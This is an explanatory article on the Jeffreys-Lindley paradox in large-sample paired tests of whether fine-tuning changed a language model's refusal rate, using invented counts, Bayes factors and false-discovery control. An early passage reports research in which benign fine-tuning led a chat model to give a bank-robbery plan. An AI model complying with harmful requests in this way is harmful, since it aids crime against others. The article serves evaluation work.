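# The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox in large-sample tests of whether fine-tuning changed a language model's behaviour

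## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, named after the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley, occurs when a significance test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed but a Bayesian analysis of the same data supports it. This can happen in large samples, and researchers now compare language models on samples large enough to produce it.

Many of these comparisons concern fine-tuning, which Stanford HAI's *What is Fine-Tuning?* defines as further training of an existing model on data from a particular task or field, such as legal documents. Fine-tuning is one kind of intervention, which is a deliberate change to a model. The original model is the model before the intervention, and the tuned model is the model after it.

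Developers usually check whether an intervention achieved its purpose, but it can also have side effects. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, list shifts in style, persona and coherence among them. A much-studied side effect is a change in how often a model refuses requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they trained it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. A version given the same amount of training on maths word problems still refused. Of the 138 fine-tuned models in the study, 84 had a rate of compliance with harmful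 requests at least ten percentage points higher than their originals.

Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's refusals. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), fine-tuning for a warmer tone cut one model's refusals on 14,000 medical questions from 633 to 50, but raised another model's refusals on 14,000 trivia questions from 14 to 147. A developer therefore can't assume which way a side effect will go.

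### Who asks, and with how many prompts

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes two parties who need to know whether a model's behaviour has changed: a developer who keeps fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task after it has passed its safety evaluations, and a regulator who wants to check that a deployed model still behaves like the version they certified. The paper offers a test that tolerates changes below a chosen size.

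The regulator has the harder job, because it can only send prompts to the model and read the answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit measures the model served under one identifier on one date, and that the provider may since have changed the model behind that identifier. *Silent Updates* (2026) concludes that compliance documents may therefore describe a different model from the one users get.

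A few hundred prompts are plenty to detect a large side effect. Cao and colleagues measured their ten-point changes on 288 harmful requests. But developers also care about much smaller differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares how often successive models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 5, 0.03% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.01% for Claude Fable 5. At a rate of 0.03%, ten thousand prompts would produce three refusals on average, far too few to distinguish 0.03% from 0.01%.

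Large prompt sets are also easy to find. OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, contains 80,000. Pope and colleagues drew on one bank of 23,679 prompts and another of 135,000 statements. A second language model can label each answer as a refusal or not, so nobody has to read them. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used this method on over 7.1 million answers from 21 models, roughly 340,000 per model. Developers can also use real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

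### The paired comparison

The natural design is to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers one prompt at a time, much as medical researchers measure the same patients before and after a treatment. A disagreement in scored behaviour, where one model refuses and the other complies, is called a flip.

An invented example shows how the analysis works. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a chat model for customer service and wants to know whether the training changed how often it refuses. The developer sends 100,000 prompts to both models, labels every answer, and gets these counts:

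| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model complies |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Original model refuses** | 9,570 | 2,430 |
| **Original model complies** | 2,570 | 85,430 |

The original model refused 12,000 prompts and the tuned model refused 12,140, so the net change (the tuned model's refusal rate minus the original's) is 0.14 percentage points. Of the 5,000 flips, a flip rate of 5%, 2,570 were towards refusal and 2,430 were away from it.

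The 95,000 prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference between the two rates. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this observation. Call the flips towards refusal b and the flips away from it c. If the two models have the same true refusal rate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In 5,000 tosses b should come out near 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 35. The developer's 2,570 is 70 above that, or about two standard deviations. McNemar's test expresses the gap as

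z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 140/√5,000 ≈ 1.98.

The calculation also works in percentage points, which makes the role of the sample size easier to see. Score each prompt +1 for a flip towards refusal, −1 for a flip away and 0 for agreement. The net change is the average of these scores. If the true net change is zero, the variance of a single score equals the flip rate, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show in a paper on whether faster, cheaper versions of a model have lost accuracy. The variance of the average is then the flip rate divided by the number of prompts. Its square root is the standard error (SE), the typical size of the random error in the estimate:

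SE = √(0.05/100,000) ≈ 0.00071, or about 0.071 percentage points.

Dividing the change of 0.14 points by its standard error of 0.071 points gives the same z of 1.98, up to rounding. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. With 288 prompts and the same flip rate, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and a change of 0.14 points would be too small to detect.

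The result depends on pairing the responses by prompt. If the developer had kept only the two totals, 12,000 and 12,140, and treated them as coming from separate sets of prompts, the standard error would have been about 0.146 points and z only 0.96, far from significant. Most of the variation in refusals comes from the prompts, since some invite refusal and most don't, and this variation cancels when both models are given the same prompts.

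The 5,000 flips do not by themselves show that the refusal rate changed. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, and its score changed on 1.3% of test examples. Switching the hardware or the serving software raised that to as much as 2.8%, still without any training. Rounding error in low-precision arithmetic caused these changes by flipping borderline answers. In these runs, the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

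Flips can also cancel out in a tuned model, where this may hide changes that matter. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), an audit of model updates on 34,136 queries, gives the example of a medical adaptation that changes a tenth of a model's legal answers. If the changes fix as many answers as they break, a test of average accuracy won't detect them. McNemar's test has the same limit because it tests only the net change, so z can be near zero even when many answers have changed.

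### What the p-value measures

The invented example tests the hypothesis that the true net change is exactly zero. Statisticians call this a point null because it specifies a single value. The true net change is the difference in refusal rates over the whole population of prompts from which the developer's 100,000 are a sample.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no change. In the example, it is the probability that the numbers of heads and tails in 5,000 fair coin tosses differ by 140 or more. Differences in either direction count because the developer would have been just as interested in a fall in refusals. For z = 1.98, the p-value is about 0.048.

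Before the test, the developer also has to choose a significance level, the threshold below which a p-value counts as significant. The usual choice is 0.05. At that level, about one comparison in twenty will look significant even when nothing has changed. The invented result has a p-value only a little below the threshold, which makes it a just-significant result. If one of the 2,570 prompts had flipped the other way, the surplus would have been 138 and the p-value 0.051.

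Computing a p-value requires assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot also measure how probable that hypothesis is. A p-value of 0.048 therefore does not mean there is a 4.8% probability that refusal did not change. This misreading is common enough that the American Statistical Association issued a statement about p-values in 2016. One of its six principles, as Retraction Watch (2016) reported them, is that p-values do not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) explain their p-values correctly in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They applied McNemar's test to refusals with and without an opening line such as "I am a defense lawyer", and wrote that if the line had no effect, an increase this large would occur with probability below 0.01.

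*Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies*, a paper on Bayesian methods for behavioural research, describes the p-value as the inverse of what most researchers want. They want the probability of the hypothesis given the data, but the p-value is a probability of data given the hypothesis. These probabilities can be very different. For example, nearly every heavy snowfall comes on a cold day, but most cold days have no heavy snowfall.

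### From surprise to belief

Calculating the probability of "no change" from the data also requires the prior, which is the probability the developer gave to "no change" before seeing any counts, and the probability of the same data if refusal did change.

An improbable result is evidence against "no change" only if it would have been more probable under a change. If nothing changed, the probability that exactly 2,570 of 5,000 flips are towards refusal is about 0.0016. But every one of the 5,001 possible counts is improbable, and even the most likely, 2,500, has a probability of only 0.011.

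The Bayes factor, BF01, makes this comparison by dividing the probability of the data under the null by their probability under the alternative. A BF01 of 4 would mean that the developer's counts were four times more probable if refusal stayed the same than if it changed, and a BF01 of ¼ would mean the reverse. But "refusal changed" doesn't give the counts a definite probability, because true changes of 0.1 points and 10 points would make very different counts likely. The developer therefore has to decide how plausible each size of change is and average the probability of the counts over the sizes, weighted by plausibility. This distribution of sizes is also a prior, one that applies within the alternative.

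Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the odds after the data:

(odds of "no change" after the data) = BF01 × (odds of "no change" before the data).

The posterior is the probability that corresponds to the new odds. Suppose, for illustration, that BF01 were ⅓, so that the counts were three times as probable under a change as under no change. A developer who began with even odds would end with odds of 1 to 3, a posterior probability of 25% for "no change". Suppose someone else got the same counts, and so the same p-value of 0.048, after moving the model to different hardware without any training. This person has good reason to begin at 99% for "no change", or odds of 99 to 1, and would end with odds of 33 to 1, a posterior of 97%.

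The ⅓ is made up, and McNemar's test can't supply the real figure. The test uses only the two counts of flips, without any assumption about how large a change fine-tuning might plausibly cause or how probable a change was to begin with. It shows that a surplus of 140 would be fairly unusual if the true net change were zero, but whether the developer should believe that refusal changed also depends on those two assumptions.

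## How the same data can reject "no change" and support it

To calculate a Bayes factor for the invented example, the developer can start with the simplest assumption about the alternative, which is that every split of the 5,000 flips is equally likely in advance, from all away from refusal to all towards it. Each possible count then has a probability of 1/5,001, or about 0.0002. If the refusal rate did not change, the observed count of 2,570 has a probability of about 0.0016.

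The developer's counts are therefore about eight times more probable under "no change". Someone who started with even odds would end with an 89% probability that the refusal rate stayed the same, even though the same data reject that hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The conflict gets worse as the number of prompts grows.

### Deriving the Bayes factor

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) explains Jeffreys's method for physicists. The method puts part of the prior probability on a net change of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. A normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero is a convenient way to spread it. The curve's standard deviation is the prior width, tau, which expresses how large a change the developer would expect if there is one. Changes smaller than tau are common under this prior, and changes several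 times larger are very rare.

The developer's estimate of the net change, d, is the true change plus a random error, which in a large sample follows a normal distribution with standard deviation SE. The two hypotheses then predict different estimates:

- If there is no change, d is pure error. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance SE².
- If there is a change, d is the sum of a true change with variance tau² and an error with variance SE². The variances of independent quantities add, so d follows a wider normal distribution with mean zero and variance tau² + SE².

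The wider curve already includes the average over possible changes that a Bayes factor requires. In *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Wijayatunga (2025) writes this average as an integral over all the true changes that the alternative allows. For normal distributions, the integral gives the wider curve.

BF01 is the height of the narrow curve at the observed estimate, divided by the height of the wide one. A normal curve with standard deviation s has height exp(−d²/2s²)/(s√(2π)) at a distance d from its centre. Dividing one height by the other gives

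BF01 = √((tau² + SE²)/SE²) · exp(−½d² · [1/SE² − 1/(tau² + SE²)]).

Writing r for tau/SE, and z·SE for d, simplifies this to

BF01 = √(1 + r²) · exp(−½z² · r²/(1 + r²)).

The exponential factor shrinks as z grows, so an estimate many standard errors from zero is evidence against "no change". The square-root factor grows as the standard error becomes small compared with tau, which favours "no change".

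When r is large, the formula is very close to r · exp(−½z²), the approximation that Cousins gives. For a just-significant result with z = 1.96, the exponential is about 0.15 at any sample size, so BF01 is roughly 0.15 × r. Since SE shrinks like 1/√n, r and BF01 grow in proportion to √n, while the p-value stays at 0.05.

### The same p-value at different sample sizes

The calculation requires a value for tau. A common convention, which *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) also uses, sets tau equal to sigma, the standard deviation of a single observation (here, one prompt's score). The standard error is sigma/√n, so r is √n. The table assumes even prior odds and z = 1.96 in every row.

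| Prompts | Estimate as a share of tau | BF01 | Posterior probability of "no change" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 15 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.62% | 46 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 146 | 99.3% |

Below about 42 prompts, BF01 is less than 1, so the result is evidence against "no change" under both methods. Above that, a researcher would report the result in every row as significant, yet it makes "no change" more probable than it was before.

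Setting tau = sigma gives a very wide prior for refusal rates. In the invented example, sigma is 22 percentage points, but the net change can't exceed five points because only 5% of responses flip. With this conventional prior, BF01 for the developer's counts is 45. With a tau of one point, it is only about 2. BF01 eventually grows like √n for any fixed tau, but with a narrower prior the conflict appears only in larger samples.

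Wijayatunga discusses a real test of extrasensory perception with 104,490,000 trials. By chance alone, half the trials should succeed. The experimenters counted 52,263,471 successes, a rate of 50.018%. In a sample this large, an excess of 0.018 percentage points is 3.6 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0003. But if every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely under the alternative, the Bayes factor is 12 in favour of chance, a figure Robert also cites. Wijayatunga thinks no test is needed here, because the estimate is extremely precise and 50.018% is 50% for most purposes.

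### Why a significant estimate can favour "no change"

A just-significant estimate is always about two standard errors from zero, but the standard error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If tau = sigma, the estimate is a fifth of tau with 100 prompts, which is an ordinary size for a real change, but less than a hundredth of tau with 100,000 prompts. An estimate that close to zero is only slightly further away than usual if nothing changed, whereas a real change would probably have produced a much larger one.

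About 15% of the alternative's prior probability falls on true changes within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate with 100 prompts, but only about 0.5% does with 100,000. The remaining 99.5% falls on changes that fit the data poorly, which lowers the alternative's average fit.

Jeffreys described this in 1936 as a choice between two coincidences. An estimate two standard errors from zero is a mild coincidence if there is no change. But if the change could have been anywhere in a wide range, an estimate so close to zero is a much greater coincidence. He advised accepting whichever hypothesis requires the smaller coincidence.

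The statistician Jack Good illustrated the point with a bag of balls, and Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, give a version with ten. The null hypothesis is that five balls are white and five are black. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. Three possible results all have a p-value of about 0.006:

| Draws | White | Share white | Comparison of five white balls with six |
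|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 200 | 120 | 60% | Result 56 times more probable with six |
| 780 | 429 | 55% | Result about equally probable with either |
| 19,000 | 9,690 | 51% | Result about 10¹³⁵ times more probable with five |

A bag of ten balls can't be 51% white, so the third result is overwhelming evidence for five white balls, even though a significance test rejects that hypothesis. Unlike the share of white balls, a refusal rate can take almost any value, so some possible change always matches the estimate exactly. But the alternative gives so little weight to changes near the estimate that its average likelihood is still reduced, though far less than in the bag example.

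One could instead judge the alternative only by its best-fitting value. At z = 1.96, the data are 6.8 times more probable if the true change equals the estimate than if it is zero. This ratio is the same at every sample size, so, as Cousins points out, it agrees with the p-value. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the best-fitting value is cherry-picked, because nobody could have named it before seeing the data. Some nonzero change always fits at least as well as zero, so this comparison could never support "no change". Averaging over the prior corrects for this by penalising a hypothesis that allows many values when most of them fit badly. Physicists and statisticians often call the penalty, SE/tau, the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

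Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, gave a different explanation. A p-value is the area under a curve, covering the observed result and everything more extreme, whereas a Bayesian calculation uses the height of the curve at the observed result. The methods do differ in this way, but the growth with √n comes from averaging over the alternative. The difference between area and height can't account for it, because the comparison with the best-fitting value also uses only heights and doesn't change with the sample size.

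The p-value is still useful for judging the direction of an effect. Wagenmakers and Ly note that, if there is an effect, half the two-sided p-value is approximately the probability that its sign is opposite to that of the estimate. In the invented example, if the refusal rate changed at all, the probability that it rose is about 98%. A developer can consistently believe that there was probably no change and that any change was almost certainly an increase. Wagenmakers and Ly constructed three datasets of different sizes, each giving odds of 48 to 1 for a positive effect over a negative one. The Bayes factor favoured an effect by 2 to 1 with 20 observations, was neutral with 82, and favoured no effect by 2 to 1 with 332.

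### Jeffreys, Fisher and Lindley

Jeffreys came to the problem through seismology. In 1934 he wrote to Ronald Fisher, the statistician who popularised the 0.05 threshold, about fitting equations to the travel times of earthquake waves. Researchers usually kept a term in the equation if it exceeded an arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and Jeffreys wanted a rule he could justify. A year later he published Bayesian tests for several common problems, which implied that no fixed multiple of the standard error could be right for all sample sizes. In 1936 he warned that with 100,000 observations, researchers would accept effects between 2 and 3.33 standard errors as genuine even though the data had made them less probable.

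Jeffreys also gave an example from astronomy, an unexplained motion in the orbit of Venus. Estimated from 12,319 observations, the motion was 3.5 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004. If genuine, it would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. Jeffreys's test gave odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of random error, but this result depended on how he set up the test. Setting tau = sigma would give odds of about 4 to 1 against random error. The astronomer Arthur Eddington also regarded the motion as random, partly because it was the most extreme of 15 such quantities. When Jeffreys asked Fisher about it in 1937, Fisher was inclined to trust Eddington, but added that the p-value of 0.006, which allowed for the 15 quantities, would normally be small enough to claim significance.

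Fisher held that a correctly calculated p-value fully accounts for sample size, so the same value carries equal weight in a small study and a large one. Jeffreys's formulas contradict this, but he played down the practical consequences, telling Fisher that they would disagree about a particular case only "once in a blue moon".

Lindley made the conflict famous twenty years later. He proved that for any significance level and any prior probability of the null above zero, there is a sample size at which a result is just significant and the null still has a high posterior probability. At the 0.05 level, he wrote, one can be "95 % confident" that the null is false and have "95 % belief" that it is true. Two pages later he withdrew the claim about confidence, because a confidence interval assumes initial ignorance about the quantity, and someone who gives zero a special prior probability is not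 ignorant about it. He kept his main argument, that a measure of conviction should mean the same thing each time someone uses it and that a 5% significance level does not.

According to Shafer (1982), Lindley was the first to call the disagreement a paradox, and for a time it carried only his name. Lindley credited Jeffreys, but thought that Jeffreys had not emphasised the differences between the two approaches. Wagenmakers and Ly reject that criticism. They trace the argument through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957, and find that he wrote almost all his Bayes factors with the same √n term. In their view, the paradox was central to his system because he considered it a consequence of any sensible measure of evidence. Failing to find an effect in a very thorough search should strengthen the belief that the effect does not exist.

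### How large a sample the contrast needs

In *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, Lovric (2025) tabulates the sample sizes at which a p-value of 0.05 coincides with a 95% posterior probability of "no change", given even prior odds. A normal prior with tau = sigma requires about 16,800 observations, and Lindley's set-up requires about 105,700. Lindley spread the alternative evenly over an interval but left the interval's width out of his formula, which Maurice Bartlett corrected the same year. Lindley's figures are right if the interval is one sigma wide. That interval concentrates the alternative more closely around zero than the normal prior does, so it requires a larger sample. Lindley wrote that the contrast needs about 10,000 observations, but his table gives a posterior of only 85% at that size and 95% near 100,000.

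Lindley's full contrast requires a far larger sample when the p-value is smaller. With the normal prior, a p-value of 0.01 and a 99% posterior probability of no change require about 7.46 million observations (Lovric's table gives 2,195,961, which doesn't follow from the formula). A p-value of 0.005 and a posterior probability of 99.5% require about 105 million. A test on 100,000 prompts can therefore produce the full contrast with a just-significant result, but not with a p-value of 0.005.

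Jeffreys expected conflicting results to be very rare. Lovric disagrees, and cites simulations in which they occur regularly in large samples. How often they occur depends mostly on how often there is truly no change. With 100,000 prompts and tau = sigma, BF01 favours "no change" when |z| is below about 3.39. If nothing changed, |z| falls between 1.96 and 3.39 just under 5% of the time. So a team that tests many interventions that have no effect will see the conflict in about one comparison in twenty, and in almost every false alarm. The conflict will hardly ever occur if all the interventions have large effects.

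### When there is a real change

The derivation holds z at 1.96 as the sample grows, but a real experiment does not. In Wijayatunga's equations, z stays constant only if the estimate shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so quadrupling the number of prompts would have to halve the estimate. Robert argues that this makes the limiting case of little statistical interest. If there is no change, z varies randomly between samples, whatever their size. If there is a real change of fixed size, the estimate settles near the true value while the standard error keeps shrinking, so z grows in proportion to √n. The exponential in BF01 then falls much faster than the square root rises, and both methods reject "no change".

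Suppose that the true change in the invented example is 0.14 percentage points, and that the estimate equals it at every sample size. With a flip rate of 5% and tau = sigma, the results would be:

| Prompts | z | p-value | BF01 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 1.98 | 0.048 | 45 |
| 400,000 | 3.96 | below 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.26 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.000003 |

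The methods disagree only between about 98,000 prompts, where the result becomes significant, and about 324,000, where BF01 falls below 1. Lindley's paper includes a real dataset on which they agree. In a telepathy experiment with 37,100 trials, a Mrs Stewart guessed correctly 9,410 times, compared with about 7,420 expected by chance. The z-score is about 26, so both methods decisively reject chance, though neither can rule out a flaw in the experiment.

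When the methods disagree, the Bayes factor may be wrong. At 100,000 prompts, the hypothetical developer gets a BF01 of 45 in favour of "no change" when the rate really has risen by 0.14 points. The statistician José Bernardo, whom Cousins quotes, objects that Jeffreys's approach wrongly accepts the null at any sample size if the true value is within a few standard errors of the null value. More data narrow the range of changes that the procedure can miss but never eliminate it. Larger changes can be detected with far fewer prompts. If the true change were one percentage point, 10,000 prompts would give a z of about 4.5 and a Bayes factor of about 220 to 1 against "no change".

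## Which significant results are probably false

Suppose that the hypothetical developer compares 10,000 tuned models with their originals, using 100,000 prompts for each comparison, and that half of the tuned models refuse at a different rate from their originals. False alarms are a small minority of all the results with p-values below 0.05, but they can be the great majority of those with p-values close to 0.05.

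### All results below 0.05

The share of false alarms among all significant results depends on three quantities. The first is π0, the proportion of comparisons in which nothing changed. The others are the significance level, α, and the power, which is the probability that the test detects a change when there is one. The formula is

false share = π0·α / (π0·α + (1 − π0)·power).

The numerator is the proportion of all comparisons that give false alarms, and the denominator adds the proportion that give true detections. If π0 is 0.5, α is 0.05 and the power is close to 1, about 5% of significant results are false (0.025/0.525).

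Larger samples reduce this share by increasing the test's power. Suppose every real change were 0.14 percentage points, with a flip rate of 5%. With 10,000 prompts, the power would be only about 10%, and 34% of the significant results would be false. That share would fall to 9% with 100,000 prompts and 4.8% with a million. It can't fall much further, because the test still flags 5% of the unchanged models however many prompts the developer uses.

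So a developer who knows only that a result from a large sample was significant has good reason to believe it. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) makes a similar point about someone who starts with even odds and has little idea how large a real change would be. If this person learns only that the result was at least as extreme as some cut-off, the posterior probability of "no change" is roughly the p-value at that cut-off, so the common misreading of the p-value as the probability of "no change" is nearly correct.

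### Results close to 0.05

But the developer usually knows the p-value itself. Berger and Sellke illustrate the difference with a weighing scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light to show that the true weight is higher, perhaps much higher. If heavy objects are evidence against the null hypothesis, a stuck scale is stronger evidence than an ordinary reading of exactly 100. In the same way, "p is below 0.05" is stronger evidence than "p is 0.048", because it leaves open the possibility that p is one in a billion.

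The share of just-significant results that are false depends on how often p falls between, say, 0.04 and 0.05. If fine-tuning changed nothing, p falls in that range in 1% of comparisons, because it is below 0.05 in 5% of them and below 0.04 in 4%.

If there is a change, the answer depends on the prior width, tau. Take a tau of five percentage points, which is about 71 times the standard error of 0.071 points. The z-scores of real changes then follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 71. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 requires a z between 1.96 and 2.05 in either direction, and only about 0.1% of such a wide curve lies there. Just-significant results are therefore about nine times more probable if nothing changed. (This treats the standard error as fixed. Large changes involve more flips and so have larger standard errors, but they almost never give p-values near 0.05 anyway.)

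For the 10,000 comparisons, the expected numbers of significant results, rounded to whole numbers, are:

| p-value | No change | Real change | Share false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.001 | 5 | 4,814 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 150 | 29 | 84% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| **All below 0.05** | **250** | **4,889** | **4.9%** |

About 95% of the significant results are true, but 90% of those with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 are false. Only about 55 of the 5,139 significant results fall in that range, because most real changes are large compared with the standard error and produce tiny p-values.

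In a smaller sample, a just-significant result is better evidence of a change. With 1,000 prompts and the same tau, p falls between 0.04 and 0.05 about 1% of the time whether or not there is a change, so half of these results would be false. With 100,000 prompts, most real changes give p-values below this range, but p still falls within it about 1% of the time when there is no change. The share of false results therefore rises from 50% to 90% among just-significant results, although it falls slightly, from 6% to 4.9%, among all significant results.

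A narrower prior weakens the effect, as it does with the Bayes factor. With 100,000 prompts and a tau of one point, the ratio falls from nine to about two.

### The same effect in comparisons of learning algorithms

Berrar and Dubitzky (2017) applied the paradox to comparisons of learning algorithms in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and the Looming Reproducibility Crisis in Machine Learning*. In an extended version of the study, they simulated a common kind of experiment where researchers test several classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) on many datasets.

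The researchers trained four classifiers of the same type on artificial data and compared their accuracy with the Friedman test, which ranks the classifiers on each dataset. In half the simulations, the four classifiers were equally good. In the other half, the researchers made three worse by reversing 30 of their 1,000 predictions on each dataset. They repeated each set-up 1,000 times for every number of datasets from 5 to 50, and counted how often p fell between 0.003 and 0.03.

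When the classifiers were equally good, this happened about 25 times in 1,000, whatever the number of datasets. When three were worse, the count rose to 402 with 12 datasets, then fell to 29 with 37 datasets and 3 with 50. With 50 datasets, a p-value in this range was about nine times more probable if the classifiers were equally good than if three were worse. That ratio is uncertain because it rests on a count of three, but the decline from 402 is clear.

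The simulation uses one fixed size for the difference, so it doesn't need a prior for that size. This makes the effect easier to accept for someone who distrusts Bayesian priors, but the result depends on the size the researchers chose. If real differences were often much smaller than the simulated one, p-values between 0.003 and 0.03 would be common with 50 datasets too.

The researchers concluded that people should avoid significance tests when comparing classifiers on many datasets, but the simulation supports a narrower conclusion. With 50 datasets, the average p-value for a real difference was about 0.00002, so the test almost always detected it. If half the differences tested were real, about 95% of the results below 0.05 would be correct. The false positives would be concentrated among the larger of these p-values, where a reader could recognise them.

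Just-significant results are also hard to reproduce. Berrar found in a later paper, *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, that a result with a p-value just below 0.05 has little more than a 50% chance of replicating. He recommends a threshold of 0.003 or lower for a replication probability of about 95%. The invented example shows why barely significant results replicate so poorly. Even if refusal really rose by 0.14 points, a second sample of 100,000 prompts would give an estimate above 0.14 only about half the time. Since 0.14 is barely significant, the second result would be significant only about 51% of the time.

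### When few behaviours have changed

So far, half of the comparisons have involved a real change. But a developer looking for side effects may test hundreds of behaviours, most of which the intervention did not change.

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 behaviours, of which fine-tuning has changed ten, so π0 is 0.99, and the power is close to 1. The test will flag all ten, along with 5% of the other 990, or about 50. About 83% of the significant results are then false. The formula for the false share gives this result at any sample size with the same power, so the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is not the cause.

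Because of the paradox, just-significant results are even more likely to be false. About ten unchanged behaviours would have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. With a tau of five points, the expected number of changed behaviours in that range is about 0.01, so practically all the results there would be false.

A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false results among those the developer reports. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple way to do this:

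1. Choose the largest acceptable rate, q, such as 0.05.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with k·q/m, where m is the number of tests.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and report that result and all those with smaller p-values.

With 1,000 tests and a q of 0.05, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0005 for the tenth smallest and 0.05 for the largest. The ten real changes would usually pass easily. An unchanged behaviour in eleventh place would need a p-value of 0.00055 or less, and on average only about 0.5 of the 990 unchanged behaviours would have one that small. A p-value of 0.048 would pass only if at least 960 of the 1,000 p-values were 0.05 or less. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation between tests.

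However, the procedure controls the false share of the whole list, and results near the cut-off are less reliable than the rest. The last entry can therefore be probably false even when the list is 95% true on average. For example, with 100,000 prompts and a tau of five points, a behaviour with a p-value of 0.0005 has a Bayes factor of about 6 to 1 in favour of a change. But the prior odds were 99 to 1 against a change, so the posterior probability of "no change" is still about 94%.

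### An audit that controls false discoveries

Pope and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in their search for side effects. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the original and modified models and writes a hypothesis about how they differ, so the method doesn't start from a fixed list of behaviours.

A second language model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that the first has not seen. It reads one answer at a time, with no label showing which model produced it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each model. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, and the result is still significant after the correction with a q of 0.05, the researchers call the hypothesis validated. New prompts matter because a hypothesis will almost always fit the answers that suggested it.

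The researchers applied the method to three interventions. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on the step-by-step reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts directly in a model's weights. Unlearning tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. They used prompts from three collections, covering personality and values (Persona), descriptions of people and groups (BOLD) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs:

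| Intervention | Persona, out of 135 | BOLD, out of 50 | TruthfulQA, out of 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

If unlearning had no effect on the Persona answers, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have validated about seven of the 135 hypotheses by chance in each run. With the correction, none were validated. This is encouraging, although we don't know that the true effect was zero. The method can also detect real differences. When the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the method validated an average of 34.6 of 35 hypotheses.

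One strange side effect of the ten factual edits was that the model often drifted into discussing Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, which suggests that its effects had spread. A conventional test of yes-or-no answers on the Persona statements had found almost no change in this model.

A validated hypothesis can still describe a small difference. The researchers measured the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, where 50% is chance. For the weakest validated hypotheses about unlearning, this probability was around 57%. The correction limits how many reported differences are false, but readers need a measure like this to judge how large the differences are.

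### How strong can a p-value of 0.048 be?

The calculations for just-significant results assumed a particular value of tau. Someone who rejects that value can instead ask how low any reasonable prior could make the posterior probability of "no change".

In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage found the smallest possible BF01 when the alternative is unrestricted. It is exp(−½z²), which comes from comparing "no change" with the value that best fits the data. Starting from even odds, a p-value of 0.05 therefore leaves at least a 12.8% probability of "no change".

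Berger and Sellke thought this too generous to the alternative, and calculated the minimum under two restrictions. If increases and decreases of the same size must be equally plausible, the minimum is 22.7%. If, in addition, larger changes can't be more plausible than smaller ones, it is about 30%. The corresponding figures for the developer's z of 1.98 are:

| Restriction on the alternative | Lowest BF01 | Lowest probability of "no change" |
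|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.14 | 12% |
| Increases and decreases equally plausible | 0.28 | 22% |
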